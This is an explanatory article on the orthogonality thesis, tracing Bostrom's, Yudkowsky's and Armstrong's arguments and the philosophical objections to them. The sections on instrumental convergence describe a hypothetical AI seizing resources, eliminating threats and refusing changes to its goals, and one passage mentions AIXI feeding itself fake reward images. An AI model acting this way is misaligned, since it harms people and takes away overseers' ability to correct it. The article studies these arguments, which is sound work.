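# The orthogonality thesis and expert opinion: how the claim that intelligence does not fix values became a common premise

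## What the orthogonality thesis says and what it leaves open

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A machine far more intelligent than any human could therefore, in principle, devote itself to human welfare, calculating digits of pi or making paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, named the thesis in 2012. It has since become a standard premise in arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People use it to argue against the reassuring idea that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be good.

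Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers or users intend. According to the introductory page *What is the orthogonality thesis?*, alignment researchers broadly accept the thesis, but some critics dispute it on the basis of moral philosophy and others on the basis of how modern machine learning works. The disagreement is partly about the world and partly about wording, because people have used the same name for claims of very different strength.

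### Bostrom's wording

Bostrom (2012) writes in *The Superintelligent Will* that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, each point would stand for an agent that could conceivably exist.

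Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to given ends. This definition doesn't cover whether the ends themselves make sense. He illustrates the distinction with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man prefers agony next Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be a superb planner and so count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

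One might object that this wins the argument by definition. If "intelligence" included good sense about what is worth doing, an intelligent machine that cared only about making paperclips would be a contradiction in terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky answers in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, that a machine able to build Dyson spheres (structures that enclose a star to capture its energy) has the same power over the world whatever we call it. Bostrom gives much the same reason for using the word as he does, which is that planning skill is what matters for working out what a system would do. This is a good answer, but it settles only what the argument is about and leaves open whether planning skill can in fact exist without good ends.

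An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach something else. For most people, money is an instrumental goal. The thesis concerns only final goals, so the fact that clever agents change their plans as they learn doesn't count against it. Bostrom expects them to revise their subgoals all the time.

The hedge "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A system can only "have" a goal if the goal feeds into its decisions, which may itself take some intelligence. And an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid, and has the power to alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom treats these as weak constraints, but Stuart Armstrong (2012), in a draft of *General purpose intelligence*, writes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that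 refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple any agent that had them, such as one that took five planets' worth of material to describe. He also drops the lower end of the intelligence scale, since an intelligent agent can always be made less intelligent. He then defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

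### Three readings

Bostrom's thesis is that highly intelligent agents with nearly any final goal could exist. He means that such agents are logically possible, and he notes that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects human beings. Because the thesis covers every conceivable design, one suitable design for each goal is enough to make it true. This makes it hard to refute but also uninformative about any particular machine.

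Yudkowsky defends the stronger, equal-difficulty claim that giving an intelligent agent an arbitrary goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. He imagines aliens offering us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual trouble working out what to do, because we would only need to answer the factual questions of how many paperclips a given policy yields and how to find a policy that yields many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face only these same questions. Some goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, are impossible for any agent. But on this view, an agent could pursue for its own sake any goal that people could achieve for pay.

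The equal-difficulty claim could be false even if the possibility claim is true. Perhaps a paperclip maximiser would need a blind spot to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and that blind spot might make it a worse planner than a sane mind that made paperclips because aliens paid it to. Yudkowsky accepts that this would refute the equal-difficulty claim. The maximiser could still exist, though, as a slightly less capable planner.

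The practical claim is that making real systems more capable does not by itself give them good values. It matters most to developers because, unlike the other two claims, it is about the systems that companies actually build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses the thesis in roughly this form, that training a system to reason very well about means and ends does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good. Evidence for the practical claim has to come from real training methods. The story about the aliens does not refute someone who accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is a possible design but holds that present methods, which involve enormous amounts of human writing, give systems human values along with competence.

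None of these readings implies that bad values are likely. Suppose a hundred laboratories each build a superintelligence, and ninety-nine of the machines turn out benevolent because their engineers took great pains to make them so. The possibility claim, the equal-difficulty claim and the practical claim could all still be true. Yudkowsky uses the thesis to argue that a nice AI can be built, but also that the attempt can be botched, and that the AI would not then become nice of its own accord. Bostrom thinks it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare, but that is a separate claim about engineering and needs its own support.

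The word "orthogonal" has probably made it more common to misread the thesis as a claim about likelihood. In geometry, orthogonal lines meet at right angles, but in statistics the word often describes variables that show no correlation. A reader who has that sense in mind will think that an agent's intelligence tells us nothing about its goals. That reader may then conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly be lethal, because only a tiny fraction of conceivable goals would leave human beings alive. This conclusion assumes that the goals are picked at random, which Bostrom's argument does not. His argument concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and that does not settle how likely each one is. A person of any height can have any native language, for example, yet native speakers of Dutch are taller on average than native speakers of most other languages.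 *What is the orthogonality thesis?* also warns against assuming that a real design process is equally likely to produce any set of goals. Even careful authors can encourage the misreading. Tarsney's summary, that there is roughly "no intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals", sounds like a denial of correlation until he explains it in terms of what training fails to guarantee.

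The phrase "strong orthogonality" also has more than one meaning. Yudkowsky uses it for the equal-difficulty claim. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) defines the strong thesis as the claim that more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal can hold in every environment, and the weak thesis as the claim that for more or less any pairing there is some environment in which it can hold. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them.)

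Miller and colleagues use game theory to argue against the strong form of the thesis. In their example, an AGI wants only paperclips but lives among other agents that can partly inspect its goals. They don't trust its promises because they can see that it would break them whenever doing so produced more paperclips. The AGI therefore rewrites itself to value keeping its word, because it expects to get more paperclips overall that way. Miller and colleagues think that among many closely matched rivals, all on the edge of survival, this rewriting might continue until the survivors had nearly the same goals. An AGI far more powerful than everything around it would not need to earn trust, and in that environment they accept the thesis in full. Their argument also does not refute the equal-difficulty claim, since an AGI that valued poetry would face as much pressure to look trustworthy as one that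 valued paperclips.

### A planner with two possible goals

A small example shows why many people find the thesis close to obvious. A planner runs a workshop with a press and a kitchen. Each day it can run the press all day and make 90 paperclips, run the kitchen all day and make 60 meals, or split the day and make 30 of each. The planner has a world model M, which predicts the result of each action, and a utility function U, which scores results. It picks the action *a* for which U(M(*a*)) is highest. Its owner can set U to either U₁, which counts paperclips, or U₂, which counts meals.

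Let the model be right with probability *p*. When it is wrong, it has shuffled the three results so that each is matched to the wrong action, and the two ways of doing this are equally likely. With U₁ installed, the planner makes 90 paperclips when the model is right. When the model is wrong, the planner runs the kitchen or splits the day, making an average of 15 paperclips. Its expected output is therefore 90*p* + 15(1 − *p*), or 15 + 75*p* paperclips. Similarly, its expected output with U₂ is 60*p* + 15(1 − *p*), or 15 + 45*p* meals.

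| Accuracy of the model (*p*) | Expected output with U₁ (paperclips) | Expected output with U₂ (meals) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (guessing) | 40 paperclips, 30 meals | 40 paperclips, 30 meals |
| 0.6 | 60 paperclips, 18 meals | 24 paperclips, 42 meals |
| 0.8 | 75 paperclips, 9 meals | 12 paperclips, 51 meals |
| 1 | 90 paperclips, 0 meals | 0 paperclips, 60 meals |

Better prediction helps the planner with either goal. Improving it doesn't favour one goal over the other, because an engineer who wants to raise *p* compares the model's forecasts with what the workshop produced, and that comparison uses neither U₁ nor U₂. Tarsney makes the general point about expected-utility maximisers, agents that always take the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. The assumption that an agent is one of these concerns how it reasons and is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

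The top row is worth a second look. A planner that can only guess produces the same results whichever goal it has. The goal starts to matter as the planner learns, and the paperclip planner feeds fewer and fewer people without bearing them any ill will. (This last effect depends on the numbers. Had the press turned out bread as a by-product, paperclips and meals could have risen together.)

The example assumes that goals and knowledge are separate, so that one can upgrade M and leave U alone. Armstrong acknowledges this assumption in *General purpose intelligence*. He writes that the thesis is simple to show for an agent whose utility function is separate from its planning module, because one function can be replaced with another, but that neural networks, genetic algorithms and human beings are not structured this way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that scenarios about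 paperclip maximisers are highly unrealistic because they presuppose an absolute separation of intelligence from values. It holds that evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

This is a plausible description of animals. It is a weak objection to the possibility claim, which requires only that, for each goal, one possible design keeps goals and knowledge separate. It is a stronger objection to the practical claim if the systems people build turn out to resemble organisms more than the workshop planner. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models keep goals and knowledge separate.

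The planner also cannot rewrite U. Yudkowsky concedes that the simplest mathematical specifications of such agents share this limit, and that an agent able to reflect on itself might in theory behave differently. He sees no hint of such a difference in the work so far on self-modifying agents.

### Moral knowledge and motivation

People who deny the thesis often imagine a machine that works out what is right and then acts on it. Whether every sufficiently intelligent machine would do this depends on old questions in moral philosophy.

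The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives a minimal definition of moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Some accounts add that these facts hold independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The argument about AI needs this addition, because a very alien mind would have no obvious reason to care about moral truths that depended on human attitudes.

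According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, beliefs never move an agent to act without a desire. Someone who believes an antibiotic will cure their infection won't go to the pharmacy for it unless they want to get well. Humeans think the same is true of moral beliefs. Two people can both believe they have a duty to support famine relief, yet only one of them donates. Anti-Humeans reply that the other person must have a competing motive or differ in some further belief. The Humean view is probably still dominant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), although a number of prominent philosophers reject it.

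Motivational internalism is the view that whoever sincerely judges an act right is to some degree motivated to do it. Internalists allow that depression, weakness of will or a stronger desire can defeat this motive. Philosophers test the view on the "amoralist", a person who seems to make moral judgments but is completely indifferent to them. Internalists think the amoralist is either insincere or confused about what moral words mean, while externalists think a person can make real moral judgments and still be indifferent to them.

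None of these views contradicts the orthogonality thesis by itself. A realist can hold that the moral facts are there and that plenty of clever agents ignore them. An internalist can hold that a paperclip maximiser never makes a sincere moral judgment and merely predicts, very accurately, which things human beings will call right. To rule the maximiser out, one has to combine several claims:

- There are moral facts, and they do not depend on what anyone wants.
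- Any sufficiently intelligent agent comes to know them.
- This knowledge motivates any agent that has it, whatever the agent wanted before.
- The moral motive beats every other motive.

The package combines moral realism, a rejection of the Humean theory, and a much stronger internalism than usual. Plato may have held a similar view. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who read Plato as thinking that knowledge of the Good overrules all contrary inclinations, and so Plato would have trusted his philosopher-kings with unchecked power.

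Anyone who rejects one of these four claims can keep the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom points out that an agent might plan impeccably but lack a faculty needed to grasp moral facts, or might have standing desires strong enough to override any moral beliefs it acquires. He welcomes support from Hume but does not rely on it. The claim that moral motives always override other motives looks like the weakest of the four, since contemporary philosophers, apparently without exception, deny that they ordinarily do.

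If we drop that claim and keep the other three, every superintelligence would have some motivation to do good. A pure paperclip maximiser could not exist, but a machine that cared slightly about morality and enormously about paperclips could, and it could still endanger people. Yudkowsky thinks even a slight motivation shared by all superintelligences would contradict the thesis, though Bostrom's "more or less" seems loose enough to allow it. Yudkowsky coined the term "universalist moral internalism" for the view that what is right must motivate any mind that understands it, and he distinguishes it from what philosophers usually mean by internalism.

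### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's 2012 paper contains another thesis, instrumental convergence, which people easily confuse with orthogonality. It claims that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means, such as resources and survival. Suppose the workshop planner has a fourth action: it can spend today building a larger generator, which will double its output on every later day. If it plans more than a few days ahead, it will build the generator whether U₁ or U₂ is installed, as a means to either final goal.

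The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses could each be true without the other. If every superintelligence had good values, orthogonality would be false, but these systems would still have reason to seek resources for doing good. Conversely, final goals might vary as freely as Bostrom supposes but have fewer means in common than he expected. Tarsney reports that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts some convergent instrumental goals but doubts that power is one of them. Tarsney's own formal analysis finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. He thinks the claim may be of limited use for predicting behaviour, though more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

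The worry that an AI would resist changes to its goals also comes from instrumental convergence. A paperclip maximiser that let someone turn it into a thumbtack maximiser would end up with fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to refuse.

The argument for catastrophe relies on both theses and on further premises. If orthogonality is true, intelligence does not guarantee humane final goals. According to instrumental convergence, a machine with a goal as harmless-sounding as calculating pi might have reason to seize resources and eliminate whatever threatened it. Tarsney adds the premises that it is hard to be confident, before releasing a system, that its designers have trained such tendencies out of it, and that a superhuman agent seeking power would be catastrophic for humanity. A person can accept orthogonality but reject the conclusion because they doubt any of the later premises, so their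 estimate of the danger from AI is poor evidence of what they think about orthogonality.

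## Before 2012: the expectation that smarter machines would be better ones

Several early writers on superintelligent machines expected them to be morally better than people. Some thought a good enough reasoner would work out what is right and do it. Others thought whatever had made people kinder over the centuries would do the same for machines. Both groups held a form of the convergence view, that sufficiently intelligent agents tend towards the same, or morally better, goals. Yudkowsky, who now defends one of the stronger versions of the orthogonality thesis, also held the convergence view in the late 1990s.

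### Reason and evolution as routes to morality

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) makes the classic case that reason itself yields moral requirements. Kant asks whether a person could will that everyone act on the principle they are acting on. Suppose someone borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. If everybody did this, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would stop working, so the borrower can't consistently will it as a universal law. This test doesn't depend on human feelings, and Kant thought it bound every rational being, which would presumably include a rational machine.

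But Kant did not think that rational beings always obey the moral law. People have conflicting inclinations, which is why they experience morality as a command. Only a being without such inclinations, which Kant calls a holy will, does right as a matter of course. The case against orthogonality also requires that moral motives always win, so Kant's argument is not enough to support it.

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, was optimistic for different reasons. He had written about the subject in *Ethics for Machines* (2000), and in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, he argued that human beings have become better because they have become smarter, and that machines would continue the trend to "hyperhuman morality". He expected them to be more honest than we are and free of our animal heritage. This was his reply to people who worried that a psychopathic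 AI would suddenly reach a superhuman level and take over. In a talk also called *Ethics for Machines*, he predicted that in 50 years "AIs are essentially the only really moral creatures" and that people would learn their morals from them.

Hall predicted that if people gave the first AIs certain good traits, evolution would preserve those traits even as the AIs' motives changed beyond recognition. This is a forecast about which machines will exist and survive, so it doesn't contradict the possibility claim. The human precedent is also weaker than it looks, because people who reasoned their way to better morals already sympathised with others and cared what their neighbours thought of them, while a machine might do neither.

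In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, Voss, another futurist, accused Hall of "rejecting the possibility of a rationally derived morality" and of overlooking how much high-level intelligence matters to morality. The complaint suggests that Hall was not a Kantian. So even people who took machine morality seriously disagreed about whether it would come from reasoning.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

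Yudkowsky's change of mind is unusually well documented, mostly in his own writing. He described it in a series of blog posts in September 2008, which call his former selves "Eliezer1997", "Eliezer2000" and so on, and criticize all of them harshly.

In 1997 Eliezer Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would find out what was right and do it. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructs the argument he then had for building one as soon as possible. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so it makes no difference what anyone builds. If life does have a meaning, humans have failed to find it in thousands of years, and a superintelligence could find it for us.

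We can write this as a bet. Let *q* be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, and let *G* be the good that a superintelligence would do in that case. The expected advantage of building it is *qG* + (1 − *q*) × 0, or *qG*. This is positive for any *q* above zero, so doubts about the meaning of life don't change the choice.

But the bet leaves out the case in which outcomes matter enormously to human beings but do not motivate the machine. Suppose this case has probability *r* and the machine would then do harm *H*. If *q* now covers only the case in which the machine acts on what is right, the expected advantage becomes *qG* − *rH*, which could easily be negative. Yudkowsky writes that he missed this because he thought of "should" as a kind of pure compellingness, so that any mind that derived a "should" would have to follow it. He had assumed, without noticing,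 that whatever would compel an arbitrary mind is what people mean by "right".

He knew the standard objection that no "ought" follows from pure logic, because an "ought" can only come from another "ought". He answered that the same reasoning would show that nothing exists, since every cause needs an earlier cause. He concluded that morality, like existence and consciousness, was too hard a problem for humans, which gave him another reason to build something smarter.

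Yudkowsky's first doubt, which *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes as a small one, came in 2000. It occurred to him that some people would rather an AI didn't kill them even if life were meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), where Yudkowsky worked. Yudkowsky felt he owed Atkins a backup plan, so he began to ask how to write a morality into an AI that did not find one for itself. For the first time, he had to think about the details.

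He gave up the old view gradually. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he spent 2001 treating "Friendly AI", his name for AI with deliberately designed good goals, as insurance against an unlikely event. He admitted a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, but still planned to start coding as soon as he had funding.

An idea from a science-fiction story he was trying to write finally changed his mind. The story had a device that was neither intelligent nor evolved but forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how he compared this device with human intelligence and natural selection and came to see all three as what he called optimization processes. Such a process has the same two parts as the workshop planner, a model and a utility function, and with a different utility function it "would steer the future anywhere".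 He then reconsidered his 1997 design and decided that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. It would have turned everything in reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

These are memories, and Yudkowsky warns that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. One commenter thought most of the change had come about a year earlier. But *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a document from the time, supports the outline. In it, Yudkowsky apologises for still using the term "artificial intelligence" when "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

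Yudkowsky changed his mind because he found a description of intelligence that left the goal unspecified, not because of any experiment. Readers who doubt that real minds fit this description have less reason to agree with him. A commenter called Roko raised this doubt at the time, objecting that not every mind is an optimization process and that his own certainly wasn't one. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximise expected utility but thought the insight survived. He was right about the possibility claim, but Roko's objection still matters for the practical claim.

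### The space of possible minds

Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, traces the idea of mapping the possible minds to *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, a 1984 paper by the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman. Yudkowsky used the idea in June 2008 to argue against convergence. On his map, all humans fit in a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much, while artificial minds could be almost anywhere else. He thought it a mistake to ask what "AIs" will do, as if they formed a natural class like humans.

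*No Universally Compelling Arguments*, which Yudkowsky posted the next day, adds a counting argument. About two to the trillionth power minds can be specified in a trillion bits or less. Each is a chance for a claim about all of them to be false, and for a claim that at least one of them has some property to be true. So for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, there is probably a mind that doesn't accept it.

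The number of possible minds is suggestive, but it is weak evidence on its own. If reason and morality are necessarily connected, the connection holds however many possible minds there are, just as all of the infinitely many even numbers are divisible by two.

Yudkowsky's physical argument is better. Suppose a mind accepts an argument at the moment one of its transistors outputs +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out at that moment and sets the voltage to −3. Anyone who thinks the argument must convince this mind too has to explain what would stop the little grey man. The program is all there is to the mind, but Yudkowsky suspects that such people imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that reads the program and overrules it when it is wrong.

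A Kantian can accept all of this, because Kant's claim concerned rational beings, and a mind with a built-in mechanism that sabotages its reasoning may not be one. Yudkowsky's own example from statistics shows that intelligence does rule out some possible minds. Someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One mind puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7. Another starts with different assumptions, obeys the same rules of probability and arrives at 2/7. Both minds are possible, but in most barrels the second will predict badly, and a mind that predicts badly about everything can't plan well. The argument against convergence therefore needs a further claim, that a mind can reject moral arguments without becoming a worse planner. The paperclip planner makes this plausible, since none of its forecasts depend on what is right.

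One commenter on the post still defended convergence. If ethical questions have objective answers, the commenter wrote, then humans probably grasp them poorly, and an AI might "converge" on a better way to live unless we constrained it too tightly. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would be running when it judged which answers were correct, and where that code had come from. The commenter replied that if we knew this, the AI would not be smarter than us. The commenter had a point, since nobody can list a superintelligence's conclusions in advance. But a program that improves itself still needs some standard for what counts as an improvement, and the commenter gave no reason in reply to expect that standard to be a moral one.

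### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* didn't see why it was important, and suggested that this was because he had always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms. Other commenters address him as Shane, so he was probably Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. *Universal Intelligence*, a 2007 paper by Legg and his doctoral supervisor Marcus Hutter, gave a formal definition of machine intelligence. The young Yudkowsky, by contrast, had refused to define intelligence. He writes in *My Best and Worst Mistake* that he had seen too many researchers define it as something easy and then claim to have built it, but that his refusal also allowed sloppy reasoning.

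In Legg and Hutter's setting, an agent π and an environment μ take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale that stops at 1. The agent's intelligence, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward stays within that limit. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. In words, an agent is intelligent to the degree that it earns reward across a very wide range of environments, with simple environments counting for more. No algorithm can calculate K in general, so the measure is a theoretical ideal and not a usable test.

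The environment sets the goal through its reward, and the formula has no term for whether that goal is worth pursuing. Suppose one version of the workshop rewards paperclips and another rewards meals, and each needs a program of 10 bits, which gives it a weight of 1/1024. An agent that earns the full reward of 1 in both adds 2/1024 to its score, while an agent that makes paperclips whatever the reward adds only 1/1024.

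It also has no term for scruples. Some environments reward an agent for breaking a promise, and an agent that refuses on principle scores lower there than one that breaks it. Anyone who thinks about intelligence this way would find it strange to expect a very intelligent agent to also be a good one.

This follows from the definition, which a Kantian could reject. It also fits the orthogonality thesis less neatly than it seems to, because Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent serves whatever goal it is given, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about agents that already have final goals. The agent that always makes paperclips might plan as well as its rival, yet it gets half the marks in these two workshops because it has a goal of its own.

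### A small circle, and Chalmers

Few people took part in these discussions, and many of them read each other's drafts and blogs. Hall thanked the guests at a gathering called "Confronting Singularity" for comments on his ethics paper, and the Foresight Institute's notice of the paper passed on a strong recommendation from the institute's chairman, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. Yudkowsky had named Marc Geddes as a believer in a morality that no advanced mind could reject. Geddes replied on a mailing list with *The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks* (2008), an imaginary dialogue in which a superintelligence corrects Yudkowsky. Legg and Stuart Armstrong both commented on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's posts about his mistakes. A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* called Yudkowsky "one of the few people" who publicly argued that unfriendly AI would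 be fatal. Most AI researchers and philosophers took no part in these discussions, so we can't infer from them what most of either group believed.

David Chalmers, already one of the best-known philosophers of mind, brought the question to a wider academic audience in 2010 with *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. A LessWrong post of March 2011 was titled *Singularity goes mainstream (in philosophy)*. Another post on the site, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, cites work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

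Chalmers describes two views of how values relate to reason. On the Humean view, which agrees with the orthogonality thesis, rationality does not fix a system's values, so its makers must choose them carefully. On the Kantian view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would be moral. If greater intelligence also brings greater rationality of this kind, machines that rapidly became more intelligent would rapidly become more moral. That is a large assumption, because a machine could become better at planning without becoming more rational in this sense.

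Chalmers did not settle whether Kant was right. He went on to discuss how people might shape the values of such systems and confine early ones to simulated worlds, which are sensible precautions if Kant might have been wrong.

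## 2012 to 2015: Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments and the first objections

Chalmers left open whether Hume or Kant was right about reason and values. Bostrom argued in 2012 that, either way, a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong published a longer defence of this claim in 2013, and by then critics had begun to reply.

### Bostrom's case

Bostrom begins by warning against reading human motives into machines. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains would look almost identical, and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, who described old science-fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently assumed the women were attractive in themselves,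 without asking what a giant insect would find attractive. A real alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind might care about none of these and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

This removes one reason to expect machines to resemble us, but it doesn't show that a mind could be extremely intelligent and still care only about sand. One objection is that intelligence might bring moral beliefs, and those beliefs might bring new motives. This objection fails if the Humean theory is true, but Bostrom also describes three ways the thesis could be true even if that theory is false. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh any motives its beliefs produced. It might reach any level of intelligence without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or it might be built so differently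 from us that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires.

Within months, John Danaher examined these replies on his philosophy blog in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012). He breaks the objection into steps much like the claims about moral facts and motives listed earlier, and thinks the obvious weak point is the step about motivation, which Humeans reject. But if moral beliefs do motivate, he expects them to motivate very strongly, so he doubts that another desire could override them. He dismisses the reply about alien minds as "little more than a restatement" of the thesis. He has a point, because Bostrom says the reply works if someone could build such a system to pursue any given final goal, which is the claim in dispute.

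The remaining reply is that intelligence need not bring the motivating beliefs. In 2012 Danaher found this odd, since skill at planning seems to require accurate beliefs about the world. He was more sympathetic in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), which compares the reply with an argument by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. Natural selection favours whatever helps genes survive, so it could favour useful false beliefs. Similarly, a machine might get what it wants without true beliefs on every subject. Danaher adds that human designers would presumably try to give a machine true beliefs, but he admits that Bostrom's claim is hard to defeat, because it requires only that the machine lack true beliefs in one area. The workshop planner is an example, since it needs no beliefs about the worth of paperclips.

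Some readers thought Bostrom had been too cautious about Hume. One commenter on *Superintelligence 9*, a November 2014 reading-group post, said he was "splitting hairs" by distancing himself from the Humean theory. The commenter argued that we can only measure a motive's strength against other motives, so a theory in which moral beliefs motivate but are always outweighed is so close to Hume's that the difference doesn't matter.

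Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent would change its own final goals. It might do so to win trust, like the AGI that Miller and colleagues imagine, or because it already wanted to become, say, more compassionate. It might also delete part of a complicated goal to save memory, if that part was very unlikely to affect a decision. In all these cases the agent changes its goals because of what it already wants, so they don't support the idea that it would discover a better goal by reasoning.

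### Armstrong's idealised agents

Danaher also noticed that Bostrom only answers objections to the thesis and never argues for it directly. Bostrom presumably hopes that the thesis will look plausible if it survives them. Armstrong tried to argue for it directly in *General purpose intelligence*, published in the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics* in 2013, and he cites Danaher's post among the criticism that made the thesis worth defending.

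Armstrong wrote for philosophers, not for AI programmers. According to a note on the draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he wanted to counter the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". He wrote that the paper would succeed if it forced people who felt this way to argue for their position instead of treating it as the default. In the published version, he names some of them. András Kornai had drawn on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents or else be inconsistent. Mark Waser had argued that certain moralities are attractors, meaning that any AI that met a few mild conditions would drift towards them.

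Armstrong avoids the literature on moral realism because no experiment can settle whether moral realism is true. He asks instead which goals somebody could put into a machine. He points out that the trigger of a cruise missile fires even if people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would refuse.

His first example of a highly intelligent agent with an arbitrary goal is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. For each possible course of action, it calculates the reward each program predicts and averages these predictions using the weights. It then takes the first step of the course with the highest average, observes the result, and starts again.

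Suppose only two programs survive in the workshop, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so it counts for 4/5 of the average. Running the press earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right and 0 if the longer one is, so its expected reward is 0.8. Splitting the day earns 0.5 either way. AIXI therefore runs the press. If someone connects the reward to meals instead, AIXI will follow the same procedure and go to the kitchen. Hutter showed that, in a certain sense, no agent collects reward better than AIXI. Armstrong infers that the highest possible intelligence can serve any goal that someone can turn into a reward signal.

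The draft went further and claimed that AIXI could maximise any utility function. A commenter replied that this was false, because AIXI maximises only a reward that arrives through its sensors. Another asked how anyone would stop an AIXI that valued paperclips from feeding itself fake images of them. Armstrong thanked the first commenter, and the published paper refers to reward signals for "measurable" goals and leaves the difficulties of measurement aside. The correction matters more than he suggests, because strictly speaking AIXI's final goal is always reward, whatever task it is given, and it makes paperclips only while that is the best way to get reward. AIXI therefore shows that great intelligence can be used for any purpose, but not quite that it can have any final goal.

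Armstrong's other idealised example avoids this problem. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe, with unlimited computing power and a good model of physics, that predicts the consequences of any action. An obedient agent inside the universe uses these predictions to choose whichever action best serves goal G. The agent works like the workshop planner but with a perfect model, and G can concern paperclips themselves.

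Neither example could exist in our world, so Armstrong gives the unlimited agent a job. It has to design an agent that could exist here and would pursue G as effectively as possible. If it succeeds, then a highly intelligent agent with goal G is physically possible, even though its designer isn't. Anyone who denies the thesis, he concludes, must hold that for some goal G:

- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
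- A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
- A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years, huge resources and a thorough knowledge of AI.
- A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do it, and nor could any society of aliens.
- No pattern of rewards in training, and no evolutionary pressure, could produce a highly efficient agent with goal G.

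Armstrong admits that the later items all follow from the first and that he includes them to show how strong the first is. He finds the item about human societies especially hard to believe, given what we know of human nature.

These claims sound extravagant for a goal picked at random, but a commenter on the draft of *General purpose intelligence* pointed out that someone who denies the thesis needs them to be true of only one goal, out of a great many. Armstrong can reply that the words "more or less" in his thesis allow for isolated exceptions. His opponent then has to name a large class of goals that no intelligent agent could hold, as a Kantian might try to do with all immoral goals.

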